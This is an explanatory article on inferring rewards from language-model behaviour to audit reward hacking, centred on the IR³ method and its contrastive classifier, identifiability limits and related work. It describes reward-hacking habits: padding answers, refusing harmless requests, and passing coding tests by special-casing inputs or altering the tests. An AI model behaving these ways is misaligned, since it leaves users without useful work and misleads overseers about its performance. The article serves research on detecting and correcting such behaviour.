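# Inverse reinforcement learning for detecting and mitigating reward hacking in language models

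## Reward hacking and the idea of inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that look for a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies this rule and a training algorithm searches for behaviour that earns high numbers. Researchers first worked on the inverse problem in robotics and control, mostly to teach machines by demonstration.

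More recently, a few groups have applied inverse reinforcement learning to large language models to find out what a finished model learned during training, and in particular whether it learned habits that earn a high score without doing what its developers wanted. These habits are usually called reward hacking. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) propose a complete procedure, which they call IR³. It infers a reward from the model's responses, splits that reward into readable parts, finds the parts responsible for hacking, and retrains the model without them.

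### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token; the software draws one, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws an end marker. The finished text is the response, y. Reinforcement learning calls whatever chooses the actions a policy, written π, so π(y|x) is the probability that a model gives response y to prompt x. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) describe how text generation fits the terms of reinforcement learning in their survey of the field, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and an action's only effect is to add that token to the text. All of this is known exactly, but the reward is missing, since a summary or a piece of advice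 has no equivalent of winning a game.

Developers fill that gap with human judgement. By this stage they have already trained the model to imitate, first on a huge body of text and then on example answers. Now they show annotators two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better, a much easier job than writing an ideal answer. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score r such that

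P(annotators prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal scores, the annotators should be equally likely to pick either, and when the scores differ by 2, they should pick the higher-scoring response about 88 per cent of the time. The developers then freeze the reward model and adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check, such as comparing the final answer with a known one or running tests, can replace the learned reward model.

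Training does not simply push the score as high as it will go. In the standard form that Beigi and colleagues use, the algorithm looks for the policy π that maximises

E[R*(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the expected score, averaged over prompts and over the model's own responses. In the second, π₀ is the baseline model, meaning the language model as it stood before the reinforcement learning under study. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another: the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x). It is zero when the two models behave identically. The number β sets how much a given distance costs. The model that comes out at the end is the trained model, π_E. (The E is for "expert", a leftover from robotics.)

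A toy example shows the trade-off between the score and the penalty. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A with a score of 1 and B with a score of 0, and the baseline gives each half the time. The baseline's expected score is 0.5 and its penalty is zero, so its total is 0.5. A model that gives A 90 per cent of the time has an expected score of 0.9 and a KL divergence of about 0.37. With β at 0.1, its total is 0.86, well above the baseline's. With β at 2, its total is 0.16, below the baseline's, and training would settle on a smaller shift.

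The KL penalty is used because the score is imperfect, and a model that moves far from ordinary text is more likely to find outputs that are scored wrongly. But as Beigi and colleagues point out, the penalty restrains useful changes as well as harmful ones, and often reduces performance.

### Three rewards

Discussions of this subject involve three different rewards, and the literature's symbols make them easy to mix up.

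The *intended reward* is what the developers want the model to be good at, namely giving answers that are correct, useful, no longer than necessary, and safe where safety is really at stake. Usually nobody has written it down in full. The *proxy reward*, R*, is the score that training used, whether it came from a reward model or a set of tests. The *reconstructed reward*, R̂, is the function that inverse reinforcement learning fits afterwards to the model's behaviour.

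R̂ estimates R*, including any flaws in R*. If the proxy rewarded length too much, a faithful reconstruction will too, which is useful to an auditor. But recognising this as a mistake requires comparing R̂ with the intended reward, which a person has to supply, directly or through labelled examples. IR³ relies on roughly 100 to 500 responses already labelled as hacked. Beigi and colleagues list this as a limitation because it presupposes some idea of what the hacking looks like.

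### What counts as reward hacking

The name covers failures much older than chatbots. A well-known one is a program that learned to play a boat-racing game and went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing the course. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition. Informally, reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward (their term for the intended one). Formally, write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected total of two reward functions under policy π. The two are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ with

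J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, some change of behaviour improves the score on one and lowers it on the other.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is harmless, because no plan beats another on the proxy while losing to it on the true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but lower on the true reward (1 against 2), so the proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair. Leaving things out of a reward is therefore only sometimes harmless, and it is hard to tell when by inspecting the reward.

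Skalse and colleagues prove that when all randomised policies are allowed, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Almost any proxy for a language model is therefore hackable, so the definition, which concerns what optimisation could do, is a poor test of whether a particular model has hacked anything. In earlier results that Skalse and colleagues collect, optimisation often raises both rewards for a while, after which the true reward collapses and the proxy continues to rise. In one of those studies, by Pan and colleagues in 2022, optimising hand-built proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

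*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a later definition, which applies to a proxy that tracks the true reward under some base policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that is best for it earns less true reward than the base policy did. In the paper's traffic example, the proxy is average speed, the real aim is short commutes, and the base policy is typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition in a proof and describes it as less strict than the one from 2022. For a language model, the natural base policy is the baseline model. By this definition, a chatbot that has learned to ramble but is still better overall than it was before training has not hacked its reward. Papers on language models tend to use the term more loosely, for any way of raising the proxy reward that does not serve the intended goal, or that harms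 it. An auditor needs the looser sense, because the rambling is worth finding even if the chatbot has improved overall.

Three examples recur in this literature:

- **Padding.** Annotators often prefer longer answers, perhaps because longer answers tend to contain more. A reward model trained on their choices can end up giving credit for length itself, and the language model then restates the question, adds caveats and stretches its lists.
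- **Needless refusals.** Comparisons meant to teach caution can teach the reward model that refusals are safe. The language model starts turning down harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process.
- **Passing tests without doing the task.** When the score is whether a program passes its tests, a model can write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, or it can alter the tests. Beigi and colleagues cite work from 2025 by Baker and colleagues on this kind of behaviour.

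In the coding case, the developers wrote the tests, so they know exactly what the proxy is and are unsure only how the model has learned to respond to it. With padding and refusals, the proxy is a neural network that nobody can interpret. Beigi and colleagues run experiments on padding, refusals and an artificial set-up with a known "gold" reward; they mention test-gaming only as motivation.

### From teaching by demonstration to auditing

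In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They thought it could help a machine acquire a skill from an expert, or show what reward a natural system is optimising. They also found that many different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, a difficulty that has remained in the field ever since. For example, every behaviour is optimal if the reward is always zero.

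Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pursued the first use. Their example was motorway driving, which most adults can do but would struggle to write down as a formula, because it trades off many features such as speed, following distance and lane choice. They assumed that the driver's unknown reward was a weighted sum of such features. Their algorithm looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then trains a new policy on those weights. It adds that policy to the collection and repeats until the margin is negligible. They proved that the result performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward. They also said that the algorithm may never recover that reward, which hardly matters for teaching a car to drive.

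Real demonstrators make mistakes, which a method that assumes perfect behaviour handles badly. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) replaced that assumption with a probabilistic one. Among all the distributions over paths that match the demonstrator's average features, they chose the one with the highest entropy, because it adds no preferences beyond those needed for the match. In a deterministic setting such as a road map, the probability of a path is then proportional to the exponential of its reward, so better paths are exponentially more likely but worse ones remain possible. They fitted the model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Its most likely route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 79 per cent of the distance, against 72 per cent for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route.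 IR³ fits its reward by contrastive inverse reinforcement learning (C-IRL), which applies the same exponential rule as a correction to the baseline model's probabilities.

Most work that applies these ideas to language models still aims to train them. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, infer a reward from good example answers and train a model on it. They warn that a naive version of such a reward can itself be hacked. Their later survey also classes RLHF as a form of inverse reinforcement learning, since the reward model is inferred from human choices. On that view, an audit adds a second round of inference, in which somebody infers a reward from a model that developers trained on a reward inferred from people.

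Inverse reinforcement learning is easier in some ways when the demonstrator is a language model. An auditor can sample as many responses as the budget allows, and can often give the same prompts to the baseline model to see what changed. But success is harder to achieve. Abbeel and Ng needed only a policy that drove well, whatever reward produced it. An auditor already has the policy and wants to find the reward, so a guarantee of matching the demonstrator's behaviour is not enough.

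### The case its proponents make

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) argue that reward hacking can go unnoticed in RLHF because the underlying rewards are opaque. They say that studying a model's architecture does not reveal the incentives that shaped its behaviour. A reward inferred from the model's outputs might reveal them, and if that reward is a weighted sum of features, the weights can show what the model promotes or suppresses.

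According to Beigi and colleagues, the reward model is hard to interpret, and its signals are even harder to find once training has spread them through the language model's parameters. The model's responses can be observed directly, however, so their method needs only samples from the trained model and the baseline, with no access to the proxy reward or the training records. They use these samples to ask "what must this agent be optimizing for, given how it behaves?" They argue that the answer would let one tell real improvement from shortcuts and act on the shortcuts directly. Existing remedies tend to address one symptom each; a length penalty, for example, can reduce padding but does not address gamed tests.

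The IR³ paper does not claim to recover the exact reward used in training. It seeks an objective that faithfully explains the change in behaviour and is stable enough to analyse in parts. This weaker goal is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the explanation being faithful. The reconstructed reward in the paper's experiments is also a neural network, with about 98 million parameters, and until someone has broken it into intelligible parts it is no easier to interpret than the reward model it stands in for. On theoretical grounds, Skalse and colleagues suggest using learned rewards, including those from inverse reinforcement learning, as aids to training a policy and not as specifications to optimise, because hackability is so hard to rule out. The last step of IR³ conflicts with this suggestion, since it retrains the model to optimise a repaired version of the reconstructed reward.

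Several kinds of evidence bear on whether inferring a reward from behaviour can help detect and mitigate reward hacking. Theory can establish how much of a reward could be inferred from even unlimited behaviour. In controlled experiments, researchers train a model on a known reward and check whether the inference method recovers it. Detection tests measure whether the reconstructed reward separates hacked responses from honest ones, and retraining experiments test whether a model stops hacking once the suspect parts of the reward are removed. Researchers can also study models whose training reward they do not know, as a real auditor would usually have to.

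## How contrastive inverse reinforcement learning works

C-IRL starts from a formula for the model that KL-penalised training would produce if it ran to completion. The formula gives each response's probability in terms of its reward, so an auditor can invert it to infer rewards from behaviour. One term is impossible to compute, so the contrastive part of the method fits a reward without it.

### The optimum of KL-penalised training

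Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the derivation in full and credit the result to earlier work. Take a single prompt x. Training looks for the policy π with the highest average, over its own responses, of

R*(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)].

Dividing by β and changing the sign turns this into a search for the lowest average of

log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] − R*(x, y)/β.

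Since R*/β is the logarithm of exp(R*/β), the two terms merge into one:

log[π(y|x) / (π₀(y|x) · exp(R*(x, y)/β))].

The average of this expression would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values do not add up to 1 over all responses. Write Z(x) for what they do add up to:

Z(x) = Σ_y π₀(y|x) · exp(R*(x, y)/β).

Dividing the denominator by Z(x) gives a proper distribution, π*, and the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The choice of π has no effect on log Z(x), which depends only on the baseline, the reward and β. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π* itself. If training reaches the optimum, the trained model is

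π_E(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(R*(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Training multiplies the baseline probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. The factor grows more steeply when β is smaller.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the proxy reward gives too much credit for length. With β at 0.5, the formula gives these values:

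| Response | Baseline probability | Proxy reward | Trained probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.31 | −0.48 |
| Padded and correct | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Padded and wrong | 0.20 | 1.2 | 0.18 | −0.08 |

For the short answer, the baseline probability times the exponential factor is 0.5 × exp(2), or about 3.69. The same product is 6.03 for the padded correct answer and 2.20 for the padded wrong answer. The three products add up to Z, about 11.92, and dividing each product by Z gives the trained probabilities.

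The padded wrong answer has become slightly rarer, although the proxy prefers it to the short correct one. A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x), here about 1.24, and 1.2 falls just short. An auditor who merely noted which answers had become more common would therefore miss the worst flaw in this proxy. The log-ratios reveal it, as taking logarithms of the formula shows:

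R*(x, y)/β = log[π_E(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + log Z(x).

Because log Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, it cancels when two responses are compared. The log-ratio of the padded correct answer is 1.0 higher than that of the short answer, and the log-ratio of the padded wrong answer is 0.4 higher. The true reward gaps are 0.5 and 0.2, but dividing by β doubles them. An auditor who does not know β can still tell that the proxy reward is higher for both padded answers than for the short one, and that the gap is 2.5 times as large for the padded correct answer as for the padded wrong one.

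The derivation allows π to be any distribution. A real network trained for a limited number of steps only approaches the optimum, so the log-ratio also includes any other changes that training made to the model.

### Why Z(x) is out of reach

The standard way to fit a reward would be maximum likelihood, which means adjusting R̂ until the formula, with R̂ in place of R*, maximizes the probability of the trained model's observed responses. Every adjustment changes Z(x), a sum over every text the model could write. Llama 2, the model family that Beigi and colleagues use as their main baseline, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible responses of exactly 100 tokens.

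Sampling is a partial solution, since Z(x) is also the average of exp(R̂/β) over the baseline's responses. But a few very rare responses with high rewards can account for most of that average, and a sample of ordinary size will usually miss them. Z(x) can't be left out of the fit either, because it is the only term that penalizes high rewards. Without it, raising every reward would always improve the fit.

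### Guessing which response came from the trained model

C-IRL replaces the fitting problem with a classification problem. For each prompt, the auditor draws one response from the trained model and K from the baseline, shuffles them, and trains a network to pick out the trained model's response. Beigi and colleagues prove that an ideal classifier needs only the rewards to make this choice.

Label the shuffled responses y₀ to y_K. Before anyone reads them, each has the same chance, 1/(K + 1), of being the trained model's. If that response is y_i, the probability of drawing exactly this set is

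π_E(y_i|x) · ∏_{j≠i} π₀(y_j|x).

Replacing π_E with the formula for the optimum gives

[exp(R*(x, y_i)/β) / Z(x)] · ∏_j π₀(y_j|x),

where the product now runs over all K + 1 responses, because the formula for π_E supplies the baseline factor that was missing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that y_i is the trained model's response is this expression divided by the sum of the same expression over every candidate. The product, Z(x) and the factor 1/(K + 1) appear in every term, so they cancel. What remains is

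P(y_i came from π_E) = exp(R*(x, y_i)/β) / Σ_j exp(R*(x, y_j)/β).

This function, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, is the softmax. A network that scores each response and guesses according to the softmax therefore guesses as well as possible when its scores equal R*/β plus any prompt offset (a constant for each prompt, which would cancel in the same way).

The three-response example confirms the cancellation. Suppose K is 1 and the two candidates are the short correct answer and the padded correct one. The chance that the trained model wrote the padded answer and the baseline wrote the short one is 0.505 × 0.5, or 0.253. The chance of the reverse is 0.310 × 0.3, or 0.093. The probability that the padded answer came from the trained model is therefore 0.253/(0.253 + 0.093) = 0.73. The softmax gets the same number from the rewards alone, since exp(3)/(exp(3) + exp(2)) = 0.73.

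Even a perfect guesser would often be wrong. Suppose K is 4 and the candidates are three copies of the short answer, one padded correct answer and one padded wrong answer. The ideal confidence in the padded correct answer is only 0.38, compared with 0.20 for a blind guess. The network can learn the right degree of confidence only from many such sets.

Beigi and colleagues include β in their first formula but drop it when they rearrange the formula and in the proof. This slip does not affect the training procedure, but the network estimates R*/β rather than the R* their notation suggests. Training a new model on R̂ therefore reproduces the trained model only if the weight of the KL penalty is 1. Reusing the original β of 0.5 in the example would apply the reward at twice the intended strength, and the new model would give the padded correct answer 70 per cent of the time instead of 51.

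### The loss and the training procedure

Training raises the probability that the softmax assigns to the correct candidate. If y⁺ is the trained model's response and y₁⁻ to y_K⁻ are the baseline's, the loss is the average over prompts and samples of

−log [ exp(R̂(x, y⁺)) / (exp(R̂(x, y⁺)) + Σ_j exp(R̂(x, y_j⁻))) ].

van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced this loss under the name InfoNCE. (NCE stands for noise-contrastive estimation, an older technique that fits a model by making it tell real data from artificial noise.) They wanted networks to learn useful descriptions of sound, images and text without labels. In their speech experiments, for example, a network had to pick the true continuation of a recording from a set that also contained unrelated snippets. They showed that the ideal score depends only on how much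 more probable a candidate is under the true source than under the source of the wrong answers, whatever the number of wrong answers. In C-IRL the two sources are the trained model and the baseline, so the loss leads back to the log-ratio.

The choice of wrong answers matters, however. After training their network, van den Oord and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify speech sounds from its internal representation 64.6 per cent of the time if the wrong snippets used in training came from other recordings of the same speaker, and 57.3 per cent if they came from recordings of various speakers. This is probably because a network can reject a different voice without distinguishing speech sounds. In C-IRL, all the candidates answer the same prompt, so the network cannot pick the right one by its topic or by traits that the two models share.

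When K is 1, the C-IRL loss simplifies to −log σ(R̂(x, y⁺) − R̂(x, y⁻)), the same loss that developers use to train an ordinary reward model on human comparisons. C-IRL is thus reward modelling without human annotators, with the trained model's response labelled as the winner of every comparison. A single comparison gives little information when the models are close. In the three-response example, a network that gives all responses equal scores has an average loss of 0.693 on pairs, and one that assigns the true rewards still has a loss of 0.645.

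An alternative game would show the network one response at a time and have it classify the response as coming from the trained model or the baseline. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, compared the two designs for models whose normalising sum, like Z(x), depends on the input. They proved that, with enough data, comparing candidates recovers the right probabilities for any K of at least 1, if the network can represent them. The one-at-a-time version can fail unless the sum is the same for every input or the network is flexible enough to learn it for each one. They also proved that the estimate approaches the precision of maximum likelihood as K grows. Their wrong answers come from one fixed distribution, whereas the baseline's responses vary with the prompt, but the cancellation works in the same way. The comparison design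 is safer for C-IRL because Z(x) is large for prompts where the baseline already earns high rewards and small for others.

Beigi and colleagues' algorithm has two phases:

1. **Collecting responses.** For each prompt, draw one response from the trained model and K from the baseline, and store them all.
2. **Training the reward network.** Start from a pretrained text encoder with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Take a batch of prompts, score every stored response, compute the loss and adjust the network's weights to reduce it. Repeat.

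The defaults are K = 4, a dataset of 50,000 contrastive pairs, and a reward network with 98 million parameters. The network trains for three passes over the data in batches of 64, with a learning rate of 0.00001. If each of the 50,000 entries is one prompt with its five responses, an auditor has to sample 250,000 responses and train for about 2,300 updates, which is a small job by the standards of language-model training.

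The paper's description leaves the network's size unclear. It lists eight layers, a hidden dimension of 2,048 and 98 million parameters, but a standard Transformer (the usual architecture for language models) of that depth and width would have about 400 million. The appendix also says that C-IRL uses features from a language-model backbone, by default Llama-2-7B. If so, the 98 million parameters may be in addition to the backbone's seven billion.

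### Reading the reward from the models' own probabilities

C-IRL needs only samples, but some auditors have more than that. Anyone who holds the weights of both models can compute the log-ratio of a response exactly. A model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, so the log-ratio is a sum:

log[π_E(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] = Σ_t [log π_E(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π₀(y_t | x, y_<t)],

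where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is the response up to that point. In the three-response example, this calculation gives the gaps of 1.0 and 0.4 with no network, no training and no sampling error.

Rafailov and colleagues used the same relation to build a training method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). They started from the formula for annotators' choices, σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), and replaced each reward with β times the log-ratio plus β log Z(x). The log Z(x) terms cancel because both responses answer the same prompt. The developer can then train the language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, by raising the log-ratio of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. Researchers call β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] an implicit reward because it serves as the reward but exists only as a by-product of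 the language model's probabilities.

Other researchers have since used implicit rewards to score text. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) uses the sum of token differences in place of a trained reward model to estimate preferences without further annotation. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, describes the same sum as a scoring method and notes that it requires both the DPO-trained model and its reference model, which corresponds to the baseline here. The method therefore can't be used on a model whose owner provides only text output.

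Beigi and colleagues train a separate reward network, even though both sets of weights are available, because they want a reward that they can decompose. The implicit reward is tied to the language model's own probabilities, and they consider it hard to decompose. Their reward network ends in a linear layer, so the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before. If those numbers can be rewritten as a sum of meaningful features, the reward splits into one contribution per feature. The later steps of IR³ rely on this split.

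The log-ratio breaks down naturally by token. This breakdown can show, for instance, that training made "I cannot help" much more likely at the start of a response. But it has no single entry for refusal. A refusal in different words uses different tokens, so an auditor would have to recognize for herself that both are refusals.

### Why implicit rewards generalise differently

A second argument for a separate network comes from research on ordinary reward models. Several groups had noticed that implicit reward models rank unfamiliar responses less accurately than explicit ones, which compute the score with a linear layer on top of the language model's hidden representation. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to explain this gap, which is puzzling because the two kinds can share the same starting model, data and loss, and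 differ only in how they compute the score.

One existing explanation was that implicit reward models have a harder task. Raising the reward of a correct answer means raising its probability, so the model would have to learn to produce correct answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward models distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3 per cent accuracy on new examples, compared with 98.0 per cent for the explicit models, but could not generate any correct routes. Razin and colleagues also proved that an implicit model can separate right from wrong answers while its probability of giving a right one barely rises.

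Their own explanation is based on how raising the reward of one response during training affects the rewards of others. In an explicit model, the effect on a second response depends on how similar the two responses' hidden representations are. These representations capture a good deal of meaning, so a paraphrase of a preferred answer usually gains reward too. In an implicit model, the effect also depends on whether the two responses contain the same tokens. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1, so raising the probability of "yes" can lower that of "certainly" in the same position, and a paraphrase may lose reward. In a simplified setting with one-token responses and fixed representations, Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit model never does better than chance on tokens absent from its training data. An explicit model can succeed on those tokens if its representations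 are well organised.

They then trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement over disagreement with a given statement, using four handwritten responses for each. Both kinds had 100 per cent accuracy on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models still had 100 per cent accuracy, but the implicit models had about 2 per cent. Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so the implicit models had learned to prefer paraphrased disagreement.

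The differences were smaller with realistic data. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds from six language models of one to eight billion parameters on a large set of general chat comparisons. The test responses came from the same source, from reworded or translated versions of that data, or from mathematics and programming tasks.

| Test data, after training on general chat | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
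|---|---|---|
| Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The explicit models did worse in the last row. When Razin and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, the explicit models again did much better on differently worded mathematics (98.8 per cent against 51.5), and both kinds were near chance on chat and code. They conclude that implicit models rely on superficial features of wording, but leave open why such models sometimes do better on a new subject. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites similar theoretical findings that rewards assigned to individual tokens fit the training data well but often generalise poorly.

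These results support C-IRL's design only indirectly, because Razin and colleagues judge a reward by whether it predicts which response is better, while an auditor uses the log-ratio between two finished models to measure what training changed. If training made a paraphrase less likely, a low log-ratio for that paraphrase is correct. A separate reward network will tend to score the paraphrase like its original anyway. This helps when the aim is to recover a proxy reward that depends on meaning, but it is misleading when the model's habit is tied to particular words, as a stock refusal phrase might be. The mathematics and code results also suggest that a reward network fitted on chat prompts may be unreliable on programming tasks.

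An auditor with both sets of weights could combine the two methods by training a separate network to predict the differences between exact log-ratios. This would keep the linear final layer that IR³ needs, and each pair of responses would provide a precise number instead of the single noisy outcome from the guessing game. She could also compare the network's scores with the log-ratios on new prompts to find where smoothing has introduced errors.

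## What behaviour can and cannot determine about a reward

An auditor with unlimited samples and a perfect classifier would still not know everything about the proxy reward. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value. Under fairly strict assumptions, a language model's responses can identify how much more reward one answer gets than another, but not whether the developers wanted it to get more.

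### IR³'s uniqueness result

Beigi and colleagues prove that the C-IRL classifier determines the reward up to a prompt offset. An amount f(x) added to every reward for a prompt cancels in the softmax just as Z(x) did, so no data can reveal it. The converse follows from the log-odds between two candidates:

log[P(y_i came from π_E) / P(y_j came from π_E)] = R̂(x, y_i) − R̂(x, y_j).

If two rewards give the same probabilities for every candidate set, the difference in reward between any two responses to a prompt must be the same under both. The two rewards can therefore differ only by a constant that depends only on the prompt.

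Within a single prompt, the result is strong, because it covers the sizes of the gaps as well as the ranking. But the proof assumes that training reached the exact optimum and that β is 1. If β is unknown, and if the auditor isn't even sure that training pushed scores upwards, several explanations fit the earlier three-response example equally well:

| Explanation | Short and correct | Padded and correct | Padded and wrong | β | Training seeks |
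|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original proxy | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | High scores |
| Doubled reward and penalty | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1 | High scores |
| Shifted reward | 11.0 | 11.5 | 11.2 | 0.5 | High scores |
| Reversed reward | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1.2 | 0.5 | Low scores |

Each row produces the same trained model, which gives the three responses 31, 51 and 18 per cent of the time.

The second row shows the loss of scale. Suppose an auditor compares two chatbots and finds that the reconstructed gap between padded and short answers is twice as large in one. That chatbot's proxy may reward length more, or its developers may have used the same proxy with half the KL penalty. A developer who knows β can recover the scale by multiplying the gap by β, but some training runs have no single β. Beigi and colleagues, for example, start it at 0.1 in their retraining runs and adjust it as training proceeds.

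The assumption that training reached the optimum can fail in a way that hides hacks. Take a simplified model with one adjustable number per response, where a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its number. The first step of a policy-gradient method, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, changes each number in proportion to

π₀(y|x) · (R*(x, y) − average reward).

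Suppose the baseline gives an ordinary answer with probability 0.6, a weaker answer with probability 0.399 and a hack with probability 0.001, and the proxy rewards are 1.2, 1.0 and 5. The average reward is 1.124, so the changes are in the proportions 0.046, −0.049 and 0.004. If training stopped there, a perfect C-IRL classifier would score the ordinary answer highest, even though the hack's proxy reward is more than four times as large. With further training, the hack would overtake the ordinary answer. Until then, the reconstructed reward depends on how often training sampled a response as well as on its proxy reward.

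### Why scores are hard to compare across prompts

Suppose β is 1 and the proxy scores answers to a hard mathematics problem between 0.2 and 0.8, and replies to a greeting between 3.0 and 3.2. A reward network that adds a constant to each prompt's scores, so that the mathematics answers get 50.0 to 50.6 and the greetings get 0 to 0.2, has the same C-IRL loss as one that reproduces the proxy. An auditor who sorts all the responses by score and reads the top of the list would see only mathematics. The network's starting weights and the order of its training data influence these constants, and the loss does not correct them.

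She can make the scores more comparable by subtracting, for each prompt, the average score of the baseline's responses. Each score then measures how much better a response is than a typical baseline response to that prompt. This doesn't recover the original level, but often that level had no meaning. The formula for annotators' choices also uses only the difference between two responses to one prompt, so a reward model trained on those choices has arbitrary offsets of its own. The level does have meaning in programming tasks where the proxy is 1 for code that passes the tests and 0 for code that fails. After the subtraction, a prompt on which every response passes looks the same as one on which every response fails.

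Joselowitz and colleagues ran into this ambiguity when they inferred rewards from small models that they had trained to avoid toxic text. They saved a reward model after each of 60 passes over the data. Eight of these classified toxicity about equally well, with F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) above 0.80, but assigned quite different rewards. Some gave strong negative scores to toxic sentences, and others gave strong positive scores to harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength because each version could reflect a different human preference. This is doubtful, since all eight came from one run on one model, and rewards of +1 for harmless text and −9 for toxic text differ from +9 and −1 only by a constant. Their loss also keeps falling as the gap between the rewards for harmless and toxic text widens, so it doesn't determine the scale.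 They suggest bounding the range of rewards, which would limit the drift in scale but would not show which version is right.

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) try to narrow the choice with a more elaborate method in *Learning from Failures*. They treat each response as a single action and assume that the trained model's response should always score higher than the baseline's. Pairs that the fitted reward gets wrong, or nearly ties, count as failures, and the method requires a larger margin on those pairs. They prove that these extra requirements leave a strictly smaller set of possible rewards, but this helps only if the set still contains the right one. In the three-response example, the trained model still gives the short answer 31 per cent of the time. If one draws a response from each model, the trained model's response has the lower proxy reward in about 21 per cent of pairs. All of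 those pairs count as failures under the correct reward, so a method that tries to reverse them moves away from it. The softmax loss in C-IRL does not require the trained model's response to score higher in every pair.

### How the general theorems apply to single responses

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. A reward qualifies if, in every situation, the policy's action leads to at least as much long-run reward as any alternative. This condition is very weak for single-turn responses without a KL penalty. An optimal model always gives a highest-scoring response, so its behaviour shows that no other response scores higher, but not how much lower the others score. A KL penalty keeps the model from dropping lower-scoring responses, and their probabilities provide information about the gaps in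 score.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly what different kinds of behaviour leave undetermined about a reward. One theorem covers agents whose probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with the action's value, including agents trained with a bonus for randomness, weighted by β. Training with a KL penalty is equivalent to using this bonus with β log π₀ added to the reward, where π₀ is the known baseline policy. If β is also known, the agent's behaviour determines the reward up to two kinds of change. The first moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without altering the average. It has no effect in text generation, where each action has only one outcome.

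The second is called potential shaping. It assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state s, with zero for finished states, and changes the reward for a step from s to s′ by

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the rate at which the agent discounts future reward. If a whole response counts as one action, s is the prompt and s′ is finished, so the change is just −Φ(x). That is a prompt offset, and the general theorem therefore agrees with the IR³ result.

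If each token counts as an action, potential shaping leaves more of the reward undetermined. With γ equal to 1, it can move credit between tokens while changing the response's total only by the prompt offset. A two-token response with a total reward of 1 could have earned 1 and then 0, or 0 and then 1, or 5 and then −4. An auditor who reads log-ratios token by token therefore can't conclude from a large log-ratio on "I cannot" that the reward model reacted to those words, since the reward may have come from the apology two sentences later.

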